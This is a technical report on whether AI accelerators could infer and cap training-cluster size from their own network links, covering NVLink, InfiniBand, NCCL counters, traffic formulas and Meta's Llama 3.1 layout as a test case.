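# Inferring and limiting cluster size from an AI chip's network links

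## Why cluster size matters and how accelerators are connected

One proposal for AI governance is to limit cluster size by building a mechanism into each AI accelerator that restricts how many others it can work with. An AI accelerator is a processor built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, and a cluster is all the accelerators that can work together on one job. No chip with such a mechanism exists yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty hardware mechanisms for readiness and puts chip-level networking limits in the lowest class, "speculative". Part of the difficulty is that a chip has only a handful of links to nearby devices, and these give limited information about the size of the whole cluster, which is what a regulator cares about.

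### Why a regulator might count chips

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of accelerators at once. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips over 90 to 100 days, and describes several companies racing to build clusters five times that size. Meta reported using more than 16,000 of the newer H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

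The reason for such numbers is mostly time. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, work out two minimum chip counts for the Llama model. Memory gives the lower one: 102 H100s could hold the parameters and the other values that training keeps for each of them. Computation gives the higher one, through the formula

N = C / (ρ × F × T)

where C is the number of operations the training needs, F the peak speed of one chip, ρ the fraction of that peak the chip sustains in practice, and T the time allowed. For a 60-day run the answer is 18,478 H100s, close to what Meta reported. The same figures can be turned around. The run costs about 1.1 million chip-days, so 1,000 H100s would need three years and the bare minimum of 102 would need thirty. (This is a little unfair to the small clusters, since the formula assumes perfect scaling and large clusters lose more time to communication.)

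A cap on cluster size therefore slows the training of a large model but does not prevent it. A cap that counts chips also becomes less restrictive as chips improve. Xu and colleagues' estimate for the same 60-day run falls to 8,125 chips with Nvidia's later B200.

The chips in such a job also need fast links because they constantly exchange intermediate results. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call high-bandwidth interconnection essential for training frontier systems with current techniques. This makes the links an attractive place to set a limit, which can leave each chip at full speed for smaller work, including inference (running a finished model). By Xu and colleagues' count, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B fit on 13 H100s, so a cap in the hundreds of chips would leave plenty of room to run it.

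### Reporting to an authority and enforcing on the chip

Governments have so far approached cluster size through reporting. Executive Order 14110, printed in the Federal Register (2023), directed the US Commerce Department to make cloud providers report certain large training runs by foreign customers. It described the relevant cluster as machines in one datacenter, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gbit/s, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Transitively connected machines can be linked directly or through other machines. A Commerce Department proposal in the Federal Register (2024) raised the link speed to 300 Gbit/s, left out the single-datacenter condition and asked owners of such clusters for quarterly notifications. The department thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. The number is small because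 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s computing with 16-bit numbers, or half as many with 8-bit numbers, according to Patel and Nishball's performance figures.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the US Code notes on CustomsMobile. A weakness of the approach was that, as Ansari points out, the US order and its European and British counterparts all relied on figures that developers reported about themselves, with no independent technical check.

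*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes two ways hardware could help. "Verification" improves reporting by letting a chip's user make claims that another party can check. "Operating licenses" provide enforcement, because a chip stops working unless someone renews its key, but they also tie the chip to an authority that must keep issuing renewals.

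A chip can go further and enforce a cluster-size rule itself, without sending reports to anyone. Its circuits or firmware (the low-level software built into a device) test a condition, such as whether a new connection would exceed the permitted number, and block or slow the traffic if it would. O'Gara and colleagues outline one version that fixes a chip's partners in advance and another that caps their number. Such a rule keeps owners' business private and doesn't depend on them to report honestly. But the chip has only its own data to rely on, and if someone feeds it false data, no one else finds out. An authority with reports from every chip in a building could compare them and notice inconsistencies.

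This approach is far from being a product. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) describes on-chip enforcement in general as mostly policy proposals, with few designs that an engineer could build.

### The two networks

Accelerators in a modern cluster communicate over two networks. The scale-up network, such as Nvidia's NVLink, joins the chips within one server or rack. The scale-out network, usually InfiniBand or Ethernet, joins the servers and racks to each other. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (Devraj, Bowen and Singh, 2026) describes the scale-up network as giving every pair of chips a direct path with uniform speed and delay, at roughly ten times the bandwidth of the scale-out network. Messages on the scale-out network may cross several switches and share links with other traffic, so the speed between two chips varies with the route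 and how busy it is.

The border between the two networks depends on the equipment. In the cluster used for *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), NVLink joins the eight GPUs in each server, and any larger group has to use InfiniBand. Nvidia also sells racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs, and Devraj and colleagues cite plans for 1,152. If a rule written today refers to "one scale-up network", that phrase may cover a far bigger machine in a few years.

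Three kinds of device sit between the accelerators. A switch receives data on one port and forwards it through another, so a chip can reach many others without a cable to each. A network interface controller, or NIC, connects a server or an accelerator to the scale-out network. In the H100 servers that Patel and Nishball describe, each GPU has its own NIC. The host processor is the server's CPU, which assigns work to the accelerators and can also carry data between them. In servers without a GPU switch, data travels between GPUs through the CPU over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a computer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that splitting a model's layers across eight GPUs becomes 10 to 30 times slower on that path. A rule that governs only the fast links would leave this slower path unrestricted.

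A network's topology is the pattern in which its chips and switches connect. *Scaling Fabric Technologies for AI Clusters* (Vallis, 2025) lists more than half a dozen topologies, including the mesh, in which devices link directly to several others, and the fat tree, in which switches form layers and the upper layers have enough capacity for all the chips below to communicate at full speed. The number of ports on a switch limits how many chips one layer can join, so builders add layers to connect more chips. Full speed at every layer is expensive. Patel and Nishball describe an older Meta design for up to 32,000 GPUs, in which eight "islands" are fast internally but the top layer connecting them is seven times slower.

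A small H100 cluster needs one or two layers of switches and a huge one needs more, but the extra layers are all further from the GPUs. This matters for a rule on the chip because the cable from a GPU's NIC to its first switch can be identical in both clusters.

### What the chips send each other

A training job is one run that trains one model on all or part of a cluster. Developers split the work in several ways at once, and each kind of split produces its own network traffic.

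In data parallelism, separate groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, called a model replica, and process different training examples. Each replica computes gradients, which are numbers that show how to adjust each parameter to reduce the model's errors. The replicas then add up their gradients so that they all make the same adjustment. In the simplest case a replica is a single chip, but large models do not fit on one. Patel and Nishball estimate that the parameters and training state of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters take up to 10.8 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

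Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer of the model across a group of chips. Each chip computes a partial result, and several times per layer the group must combine these results before the calculation can continue. The chips spend much of their time waiting for one another's data, so developers usually keep this traffic on the scale-up network.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model into stages of consecutive layers and gives each stage to a different chip or group of chips. Each stage passes its output, called activations, to the next stage. During training, gradients for those activations travel in the opposite direction. The traffic is heavy but goes only between neighbouring stages. Some models add expert parallelism, which spreads specialised parts of a layer over many chips and sends each piece of text to the few parts that will process it.

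The all-reduce operation adds up gradients in data parallelism and combines partial results in tensor parallelism. If four chips start with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, one on each chip, each holds 10 after an all-reduce. In training, the chips do this for long lists of numbers, position by position. As Devraj and colleagues explain, no chip can finish until every chip has contributed, because each total depends on all the inputs.

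Yet the chips do not all have to contact each other. They can pass partial sums around a ring, so that each exchanges data with only two neighbours. They can also work in stages, as Patel and Nishball describe. Chips within each island first add up their gradients, with each chip keeping the total for one slice of the list. Chips with matching slices then combine them across islands, and each island shares the finished slices internally. Every chip ends up with a total that includes contributions from the entire job, but the number of chips that contributed cannot be worked out from it.

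Patel and Nishball report a common arrangement in which tensor parallelism stays within each server, pipeline parallelism runs between servers on the same island, and data parallelism, which communicates least, runs between islands. A developer can enlarge such a job by adding replicas. This increases traffic on the slowest part of the network, the links between islands, but leaves the heavy traffic inside each server about the same.

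### Four meanings of "cluster size"

The links on a chip are the easiest thing to count, but their number is a poor guide to how many other chips it can reach. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, where each GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one to each of 18 switch chips, and can reach the other 71 GPUs through those switches.

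One could instead count a chip's peers, the accelerators it exchanges data with directly or through a switch. Devraj and colleagues ran one job on eight GPUs arranged as two tensor-parallel groups of four, with each GPU also paired with one in the other group. Each GPU therefore had four peers in a job of eight. The gap between peer count and job size widens quickly as jobs grow. A job with 128 replicas, each divided into 16 pipeline stages of eight chips, uses 16,384 chips. A chip in the middle of the pipeline has seven peers in its tensor group and two in the neighbouring stages. If the replicas add up their gradients around a ring, it has two more, for a total of 11.

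A third count includes every chip that this one could reach. The American definitions count this way, because they treat connections as transitive. This count can be too high, since a cloud provider may run hundreds of unrelated jobs in one well-connected building. It can also be too low, because it depends on how fast a link must be to qualify. Patel and Nishball describe a company that trains across several InfiniBand islands joined only by cheaper Ethernet. A high enough speed threshold would count each island as a separate cluster.

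The number of chips in the same training job matters most for a rule, because that number and the speed of each chip determine how long the training takes. The software that starts a job has this number, since it assigns every chip to its groups, but it runs on host processors that the owner controls. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that a regulator could rely on cluster-management software without opening up easy ways to tamper with it. They also find that a host processor has information about its own server's connections but may have none about the wider topology, and that NICs and switches receive information only about the devices directly attached to them.

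The accelerator can detect which of its links are active and how much data crosses them, but it also can't directly observe the size of the job. It has to infer the size from its traffic or obtain proof from the chips at the other end of those links.

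## Reading the chip's own links

The circuits at the two ends of a link detect things such as whether it works and how much data has crossed it. Other information, including the names and numbers of the devices, comes from software that the cluster's operator runs. An operator who wants to exceed a limit enforced by the chip can change what the software reports far more easily than what the circuits detect.

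### What NVML reads from each NVLink

NVML, Nvidia's software library for inspecting GPUs, runs on the host processor and gets its data through the driver, the host software that controls the GPU. The *NVML API Reference Guide* lists queries for checking whether each NVLink on a chip is active, what type of device is at the far end, that device's PCI address (the number a host uses to find a device on its PCIe connections) and how much traffic the link has carried.

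A link becomes active only after the circuits at both ends have exchanged signals, so an active link is good evidence that another device is connected, while an inactive one is weaker evidence that no device is connected. NVML also has a sleep state and a state for links that are up but closed to traffic, so a link can carry no traffic even with a working device at the far end.

The traffic counts also come from the chip's circuits. Earlier versions of NVML let host software freeze or reset the counters, but Nvidia's *NvLink Methods* marks both functions as no longer supported. For Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips, NVML can also return a short history of the raw counts in each direction, sampled about ten times a second. This record is fairly detailed, but it gives one total per link, with no breakdown by the GPU that sent or received the data.

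The far-end address depends much more on software. A host assigns PCI addresses when it starts up, and two servers can give the same address to different GPUs. The address can therefore distinguish peers within one server, but it doesn't identify a particular chip. NVIDIA's *NVSwitch and ConnectX* gives a similar warning about DCGM, the company's datacenter monitoring tool. The numbers DCGM assigns to switches and links are not stable identifiers, and software should look them up each time.

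A rule in the chip's firmware could read the circuits directly instead of going through NVML. This would give reliable readings of link activity and traffic, but without the names that the host supplies. Chips would therefore need permanent identities that they could prove to each other through a cryptographic handshake.

### Direct links and switched links

In the simplest case, NVLinks in a server run directly from one GPU to another. RWTH Aachen's *NVLink*, a help page for users of the university's computing cluster, shows the link status of a V100, an older Nvidia chip with six NVLinks. Two of the six are active, each at about 25.8 gigabytes per second. These two links could lead to one peer or two, because several links can connect the same pair of GPUs, as NVIDIA's *Topology and NVLink* explains. The addresses at the far ends of the links show how many peers there are.

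In general, a directly wired chip with L active links has at most L immediate neighbours on that network, so a V100, which has six links, can never have more than six. The whole network can be larger, because in some networks, such as the torus networks that join Google's TPUs, chips pass data along to others much further away.

Nvidia still sells small systems without a full switched network, and its Vera Rubin product page includes one that connects four GPUs through an NVLink bridge. In its larger systems, every NVLink from a GPU ends at an NVSwitch, Nvidia's switch chip for these links, so a query about the far end of a link returns the switch and not the GPUs beyond it. DCGM has the same limitation because its record of a link describes one endpoint, not the whole route.

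A GPU that writes to another GPU's memory has to send the switch a destination with the data, so circuits on the chip could in principle count the different destinations it uses. NVML's link counters do not do this. Such a count would also miss peers whenever the switch does part of the computation. According to the NVLink page, NVIDIA's switches can add up data from many GPUs. In an all-reduce of this kind, a GPU can send its numbers to the switch and receive the total back without addressing any other GPU.

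### An eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack

Each GPU in an eight-GPU H100 server has 18 NVLinks, all of which connect to the server's four NVSwitch chips. Five links go to each of two switches, and four go to each of the other two. A GPU that read the far end of all its links would therefore find only the four switches, not the other seven GPUs.

Each GPU in a server of this type has 18 links, and the same 18 lead to all seven other GPUs through the switches. Host software can make it look as if there are more. NVIDIA's *Validate the system topology/NVlink* shows a table with the entry "NV18" between the first GPU and each of the other seven, which could be misread as 126 links. The number seven comes from the host's own list of GPUs.

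The same printout lists 76 NICs, although the eight GPUs need only one each for the scale-out network. Most of the 76 are probably virtual devices, which software creates by presenting one physical NIC as several. A rule that counted NICs in the host's list would have to distinguish physical NICs from virtual ones.

The 72-GPU Blackwell rack looks much the same from one GPU, which again has 18 active links that all end at switches. The rack has 18 switch chips and 1,296 links in total. The table compares these two systems with Nvidia's other current designs.

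| System | GPUs joined by NVLink | Links per GPU | GPU links in total | Switches a GPU connects to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 18 | 144 | 4 chips |
| B200 server | 8 | 18 | 144 | 2 chips |
| Blackwell NVL72 rack | 72 | 18 | 1,296 | 18 chips |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 | 36 | 2,592 | chips in 9 trays |

The number of links per GPU turns out to be nearly useless as a measure of size. It stays at 18 while the group grows from eight GPUs to 72, then doubles while the group stays at 72. Nvidia added the extra links in Rubin for speed. (How much speed is a little unclear: NVIDIA gives 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU on its NVLink page, and NVIDIA's specifications for the rack give 3.)

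The number of different switches is more informative. A Blackwell GPU on an eight-GPU board has nine links to each of two switches, while one in the large rack has single links to 18. The reason is that a switch has a limited number of ports. If every GPU uses k ports on a switch with P ports, and there is only one layer of switches, the switch can serve at most

P / k

The number of GPUs a switch can connect is limited to its port count divided by the number of ports each GPU uses on it. In the Blackwell rack, each switch has 72 ports for GPUs and each GPU uses one, so the limit is 72. An H100 server's switches have 64 ports, and a GPU uses up to five of them, so the limit is 12, somewhat above the actual number, eight.

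The chip would have to get P, presumably from the switch's model number. The bound also fails if some of the switch's ports lead to another switch. This is not a concern for the eight-GPU H100 and B200 boards, which cannot connect to a second board over NVLink, according to NVIDIA's Fabric Manager guide. Larger systems can have such connections. For example, NVIDIA's rack-management software supports a two-cabinet version of the 72-GPU system, with "trunk" links between the switches. A GPU's own links end at a switch with or without these trunk links.

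Seventy-two GPUs is also the largest NVLink group in Nvidia's range in late 2026. The server maker Supermicro (2026) announced in September that it was shipping Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. The planned successor, Kyber, would hold 144 chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Kyber is more than a year late (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). Nvidia denies any change to its plans (Li, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, 2026).

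### Cluster and clique identifiers

NVML has two fields that identify the groups a GPU belongs to, but neither gives a group's size, which a cluster-size rule needs. NVIDIA's *nvmlGpuFabricInfo_v3_t Struct Reference* (2026) defines a cluster UUID, a long identifier for the GPU's cluster, and a clique ID, which identifies a smaller group. A clique ID of 5, for example, doesn't show whether the clique contains four GPUs or 72. "Cluster" here seems to mean the GPUs on one NVLink network, which is narrower than all the chips that can work on one job.

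The labels probably come from the rack's controller, a program that manages the NVLink switches. NVIDIA's *gRPC API*, the documentation for that program, uses the terms "domain UUID" and "partition ID" for what appear to be the same two identifiers. The operator has to supply the domain UUID and select a description of the rack's topology, and the controller waits indefinitely for both. By default, it puts all the GPUs in one partition. The operator can instead create several partitions by listing the GPUs for each, and can choose their ID numbers.

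The controller sets up NVLink routes so that the GPUs in a partition can communicate. The partition governs only NVLink, so GPUs in separate partitions or racks can still train one model together through their NICs.

Unlike the GPU, the controller can report how many GPUs are in each partition, along with their unique identifiers. It can also list every GPU and switch it has discovered, with the device and port at the other end of each link, which gives a complete map of the NVLink part of a cluster.

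The controller also performs a basic size check. It reads each cabinet's serial number from a cartridge in the cabling, compares the number of cabinets with the operator's description and reports an error if there are too many or too few. NVML has related warnings for individual GPUs. NVIDIA's *Fabric definitions* includes flags for a wrong cabinet serial number, an invalid location, too few NVLinks and a lost connection to the fabric manager.

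These checks are the closest thing in current products to a chip that tests its own surroundings. But they are meant to catch installation mistakes, and they compare the rack with the operator's own plan. An operator who wanted a larger system would write a larger plan. To serve a regulator, the checks would have to compare the rack with a description signed by someone other than the operator.

### InfiniBand and Ethernet

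The accelerator depends on the NIC to exchange data with chips outside its server or rack. In a common arrangement, the NIC reads outgoing data directly from the GPU's memory over PCIe and writes incoming data back to it. The GPU receives these requests from the same device whether the data is going to one distant GPU or to thousands. The NIC and the host software that directs it hold the information about destinations.

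An InfiniBand port has a permanent 64-bit address from its manufacturer and a shorter local address used for routing. The subnet manager, a program that runs on a switch or a server, explores the network link by link, assigns the local addresses, calculates routes and loads a forwarding table into every switch. The table lists which port the switch should use for each destination.

The local address is weak evidence of cluster size. One InfiniBand subnet has room for about 49,000 local addresses, and a port with the address 9,000 is probably not in a tiny network. But the operator controls the subnet manager, which can assign addresses in any order. The subnet manager's full list of ports is much better evidence, and host software with the right permissions can request it. But that list covers the whole subnet, including storage servers and the chips of unrelated jobs.

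Ethernet does not need an equivalent program to map the network before it can work. Each NIC has a hardware address from its manufacturer, which software can usually override, and an IP address assigned by the operator. To send data to an IP address on the same local network, a host broadcasts a request for the matching hardware address and stores the reply in a table. The table lists only devices that the host has recently communicated with, and for any device beyond a router, it lists only the router.

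Many Ethernet switches also announce their name and port number to the device at the other end of each cable. Switches do not forward these announcements, so a NIC receives them only from the first switch. This fits the observation by O'Gara and colleagues that NICs and switches receive information only about directly connected devices. InfiniBand switches are a partial exception, because their forwarding tables cover destinations across the subnet. But the subnet manager supplies those tables, so they are no more trustworthy than the operator's software.

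The most useful record in a NIC is its list of open connections. InfiniBand, and the version of Ethernet that many AI clusters use, organise these connections as queue pairs, each with one queue for data to send and one for data to receive. In the usual mode, each queue pair connects to exactly one queue pair on another NIC. Counting the different NICs at the other ends therefore gives the number of devices this NIC exchanges data with over the scale-out network.

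A chip can have more queue pairs than peer chips, because software often opens several to the same peer for speed and storage systems use them too. It can also have fewer, because one mode lets a single queue pair send to many destinations.

Even an accurate count of a chip's peers would be far smaller than the number of chips in the job. In the earlier example of a job with 16,384 chips, each chip would normally reach seven of its 11 peers over NVLink, so its NIC needs connections to only the other four. Adding replicas would lengthen the ring that sums gradients, but the NIC would still need only four connections.

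An accelerator would also need a way to obtain this list and some assurance that it is accurate. Current monitoring tools do not help much. For Nvidia's ConnectX NICs, DCGM covers health, temperature, errors and the speed of the PCIe connection to the host, but not the devices across the network. A rule could require NICs to send the accelerator a list of their connections, but then the NIC would need the same protection against tampering as the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also leave open whether limits in networking equipment would interfere with the equipment's other functions.

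### Where the useful counts are

Management software has the best counts. O'Gara and colleagues mention three Nvidia products: NCCL, the library through which GPUs in a job communicate; UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks; and DCGM. NCCL requires the number of participants in each communication group. They suggest that such software may be the easiest way for a cooperative operator to show a cluster's configuration. They also note that datacenters mix topologies and suppliers, so a regulator would have to deal with several sets of tools.

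NVLink switches also keep a partial record of traffic. NVIDIA's manual for them shows byte and packet counts in each direction for every port. Someone with access to all the switches in a rack could tell which GPUs were busy at the same time, but a single GPU doesn't have that access.

The table below lists the main signals. In the last column, "operator" means whoever runs the cluster and fully controls its host processors but does not physically tamper with the hardware.

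| Signal | Where it is held | What it shows about size | Could the operator alter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active NVLinks | The chip's circuits | The maximum number of neighbours if GPUs are directly wired; almost nothing behind a switch | Can turn links off, but a link needs a real device to become active |
| Type of device at the far end | The driver | Whether a switch may be hiding more GPUs | Yes, in the driver's answer |
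| PCI address at the far end | The host, through the driver | How many different neighbours or switches the chip has | Yes |
| NVLink traffic counts | The chip's circuits | How much data crosses each link, but not whose | Only by changing the traffic, if the chip reads its own counters |
| Cluster UUID and clique ID | The driver, probably from the rack's controller | Which NVLink group the chip is in, but not how large it is | Yes |
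| Map of the NVLink network | The rack's controller | The exact number of GPUs in the NVLink group | Yes |
| Port traffic counts | NVLink switches | Which ports are busy | Yes, in the switch software's report |
| InfiniBand addresses and routes | The subnet manager, with parts in NICs and switches | The size of the subnet, which may hold many jobs | Yes |
| Announcements from neighbours | The NIC or host | The identity of the first switch | Yes |
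| Open queue pairs | The NIC and host | How many devices the NIC exchanges data with | Yes |
| List of participants in a job | NCCL and the software that starts the job | The exact number of chips in the job | Yes |

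## Estimating the size of a training job from one chip's traffic

A chip's own traffic counters are harder to falsify than most of what its host reports, so a rule on the chip might use them to estimate the size of a training job. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B is a good test case because Meta published how it divided the work among its GPUs. Most of what one GPU could measure in that run would barely change if the job doubled in size, and the few measurements that would change could also change for other reasons.

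### The peers of one GPU in the Llama run

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes a full-scale training job on 16,384 GPUs, with 8-way tensor parallelism, 16-way pipeline parallelism and 128-way data parallelism. Each model replica therefore took 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs, and there were 128 replicas. The earlier example of a chip with 11 peers uses this layout.

Those 11 GPUs, out of 16,383 others, are seven in the tensor group, two in the pipeline and two in the gradient ring. The count is the same for GPUs at either end of the pipeline, because Meta gave each GPU several separate slices of the model, so data leaving the last GPU goes back to the first.

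Meta also ran the job at half this size, with 8,192 GPUs and 64 replicas. Under the same ring assumption, each GPU in the smaller job would also have had 11 peers, and it would still have 11 with 256 or 1,000 replicas.

The number of peers can also change while the job stays the same size. To train on very long texts, Meta added 16-way context parallelism, which splits one text among several GPUs. This layout had only eight replicas but still used 16,384 GPUs. If the new groups also passed data around rings, each GPU would have 13 peers.

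All of these counts depend on the chips using a ring. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the communication library that Meta built for its later Llama 4 models. The library uses a ring to combine gradients between replicas, because a ring puts little simultaneous traffic on congested links. For some other operations it uses recursive doubling, in which each chip exchanges data with a new partner in every round. The number of chips whose data it holds doubles each time, so 128 chips finish in seven rounds and 256 in eight.

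A chip could also exchange data with its counterpart in every other replica. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian et al., 2025) shows a 512-GPU job with eight replicas in which each GPU has nine destinations on the scale-out network. These nine could be seven counterparts and two pipeline neighbours. The table applies the three methods to the Llama layout.

| How replicas combine gradients | Peers per GPU, 128 replicas | Peers per GPU, 256 replicas |
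|---|---|---|
| Ring | 11 | 11 |
| Recursive doubling | 16 | 17 |
| Exchange with every counterpart | 136 | 264 |

Only the last method gives a count that grows in proportion to the job's size, and the developer chooses the method. A developer who chooses a ring loses little efficiency, since a ring is an efficient way to combine large amounts of data anyway.

### How much data each chip sends

The ring all-reduce has a simple formula for traffic. Suppose N chips each hold a list of gradients of size S, divided into N equal pieces. In each round, every chip passes one piece to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own numbers. After N − 1 rounds, each chip has the finished total for one piece. Another N − 1 rounds carry the finished pieces to everyone. Each chip has then sent 2(N − 1) pieces of size S/N, so the data it sends is

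V = 2(N − 1)/N × S

With four chips, each chip sends a quarter of the list six times, for a total of 1.5 times S. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which describes Nvidia's NCCL library step by step, gives the same number of sends.

The formula's result approaches 2S quickly and then changes little. It is 1.984 times S for 128 replicas and 1.992 times S for 256, a difference of 0.4%. Each GPU in the Llama run held about 3.2 billion parameters, and Meta used four bytes per gradient, so S was about 12.7 gigabytes. A plain all-reduce would have sent about 25 gigabytes from each GPU per training step, and doubling the number of replicas would have added only 0.1 gigabytes. By comparison, Meta's regular backups of the training state moved up to 4 gigabytes per GPU.

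Meta used a form of data parallelism that spreads the stored training state across replicas, which replaces the plain all-reduce with two operations. The first sums the gradients and leaves each chip with one piece of the result, and the second distributes the updated parameters. In a ring, each chip sends (N − 1)/N times the size of the data in each operation, so the total depends on N as little as it does in a plain all-reduce.

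One can turn the formula around to estimate the number of replicas:

N = 2 / (2 − V/S)

But a small error in V/S becomes a large error in N. A 1% error in the measured ratio could make a job with 128 replicas look like one with 56, or could leave the estimate with no upper limit.

The chip would also have to determine S. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) finds that one can calculate a job's traffic exactly from the model's architecture and how the developer has split it, without running the job. Inferring the architecture and split from the traffic is much harder, because many combinations produce the same traffic. A chip that holds a billion parameters and sends four-byte gradients has the same S as one that holds two billion and sends two-byte gradients.

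Other algorithms do not follow the formula. NCCL can arrange chips in a tree, where partial sums travel up to a root and the total travels back down. Inside one server, the tree is a chain. A chip in the middle of the chain sends 2S, however long the chain is, and a chip at either end sends S. *Snoopie* (2026), which presents a tool for recording traffic between GPUs, reports this pattern on an eight-GPU server, where the two GPUs at the ends moved less data than the other six. With the ring, all eight moved almost the same amount.

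A reading of 2S could therefore come from the middle chip in a chain of three or from any chip in a ring of a thousand. If a switch does the adding, each chip can send S and receive S regardless of the group's size.

### The time between gradient exchanges

The timing of training changed much more when Meta doubled the size of the job. Meta kept the batch, the amount of text processed between updates to the model, at 16 million tokens (pieces of words), so doubling the number of replicas halved each one's share from 32 sequences of text to 16.

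A standard estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. At the speeds Meta reported, a step would have taken about 11.6 seconds on 8,192 GPUs and 6.2 seconds on 16,384. Traffic between pipeline stages per step also halved, because each replica processed half as much text, while gradient traffic stayed about the same. A chip could easily measure both the shorter step time and the drop in pipeline traffic.

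It couldn't tell what caused them, though. The number of replicas is

N = (sequences in the whole batch) / (sequences per replica)

and one chip's traffic gives information only about the bottom of that fraction. Halving the whole batch while keeping the same replicas would have the same effect on the chip. Developers do change the batch: Meta started the run at 4 million tokens and doubled it twice. Low-communication training, in which replicas exchange data rarely, would weaken the signal further.

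### Delays in rings and trees

Delay does depend on the number of chips, because data has to pass through more of them. If d is the delay at each hop and B is the speed of a link, an idealised ring all-reduce takes

T = 2(N − 1) × d + V/B

For large N, the first term grows in proportion to N, while the second barely changes. In a tree, the data travels up about log₂N levels and back down, so the delay is roughly 2 × log₂N × d. The table compares how these quantities grow.

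| Replicas (N) | Data each chip sends in a ring | Hops in a ring | Hops in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.750 × S | 14 | 6 |
| 64 | 1.969 × S | 126 | 12 |
| 128 | 1.984 × S | 254 | 14 |
| 256 | 1.992 × S | 510 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 1.998 × S | 2,046 | 20 |

A ring's total delay grows with the job, since doubling the number of replicas doubles the number of hops, but each hop adds very little. Hu and colleagues give delays of about 1, 2 or 6 microseconds per hop, depending on which of three protocols NCCL uses. At 6 microseconds, going from 128 replicas to 256 would add 1.5 milliseconds in a ring and 12 microseconds in a tree. For comparison, sending one GPU's gradients once over the Llama run's 400 Gbit/s links takes about a quarter of a second.

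Ordinary variation is far larger than this. Meta found that the whole run's speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day, or 60 to 120 milliseconds on a six-second step, because midday heat affected the GPUs' clock speeds. A single slow GPU could also hold up thousands of others. In *Holmes*, Yao, Hu and colleagues measured training across tens of thousands of GPUs and found that some steps took more than twice the normal time.

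A chip could remove random noise by averaging over thousands of steps, but it would still lack a value for d, which is the bigger problem. It could time messages to its own neighbours, but the other hops in the ring may be much longer or shorter. In the large Meta network that Si and colleagues describe, the delay between GPUs in different racks is seven times that within a rack, rising to 15 times between zones of a datacenter and 30 times between buildings. A ring that crosses buildings at many points could have a longer delay than a ring with several times as many chips in one room.

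Even people with full access to the system have trouble with this calculation. Hu and colleagues considered a simple formula for NCCL's running time but rejected it as impractical because too many factors affect the result. Four GPUs in one server, for example, perform very differently from four GPUs in separate servers. Their findings helped build a detailed simulator with errors below 5%, but it works from a record of the whole job. Even a 1% error would hide the effect of adding replicas.

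### All-to-all traffic in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models use expert parallelism, and they give a chip more to go on. Each chip may have to send pieces of text to every other chip in its expert group, an operation called all-to-all. In a group of N chips, a chip that sends its data directly has N − 1 destinations. Si and colleagues model the time as

T = c × (N − 1) + S/B

where c is the time needed to prepare a message for one destination and S is now the amount of data each chip sends. With small messages, the preparation can take longer than the transfer. It accounted for about 70% of the time in a test they ran across 32 servers.

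A chip could count its destinations, or estimate N from the delay if it had a value for c. Either way, N is only the size of the expert group, and a developer can enlarge the job by adding more groups of the same size, just as with replicas.

The delay is also easy to change in software. Meta's engineers reduced c by simplifying their code, and some libraries prepare messages for many destinations in parallel, in which case the delay may not grow with N.

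Padding also makes the volume misleading. The number of pieces of text sent to each expert changes constantly, but one common way of running GPUs fixes the size of every message in advance. Each chip then has to send enough data for the worst case every time, filling any unused space with meaningless data.

Even counting a GPU's network destinations can underestimate the size of the job. Liu and colleagues explain that communication libraries often avoid sending data directly between GPUs in different positions in their servers. Data for GPU 2 in another server first goes over NVLink to GPU 2 in the sender's own server, and then across the network. With 64 servers of eight GPUs each, a GPU's NIC would have at most 63 destinations, although the GPU's data could reach 511 other GPUs.

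### The number that NCCL receives from software

NVIDIA's *Communicator Creation and Management Functions* describes a function that a program uses to set up a group, which NCCL calls a communicator. The program gives NCCL the total number of participants and a number for each one, counting from zero. Another function, described in NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator*, returns the total to any program that calls it.

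This number is reliable if the operator is honest, because the group can't work properly without all its members and a mistake would soon become obvious. But NCCL gets the total from a program that the operator controls and doesn't measure it independently. NCCL's code is also public, so a developer can change it, as Meta did for legitimate reasons when it built its own version for Llama 3.

The total may not cover the whole job either. Programs can split a communicator into smaller ones, and the Llama layout connects all 16,384 GPUs using groups of only 8, 16 and 128. Multiplying those three sizes gives the job's size here only because the layout is a regular grid and the list of groups is complete.

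Meta's later library begins with one communicator for the entire job and then splits it, but the number of GPUs at work can change during training, which a count taken at the start would miss. Si and colleagues describe a system in which a group of about 4,000 GPUs can drop out after a fault while the others continue, and a repaired group can join later.

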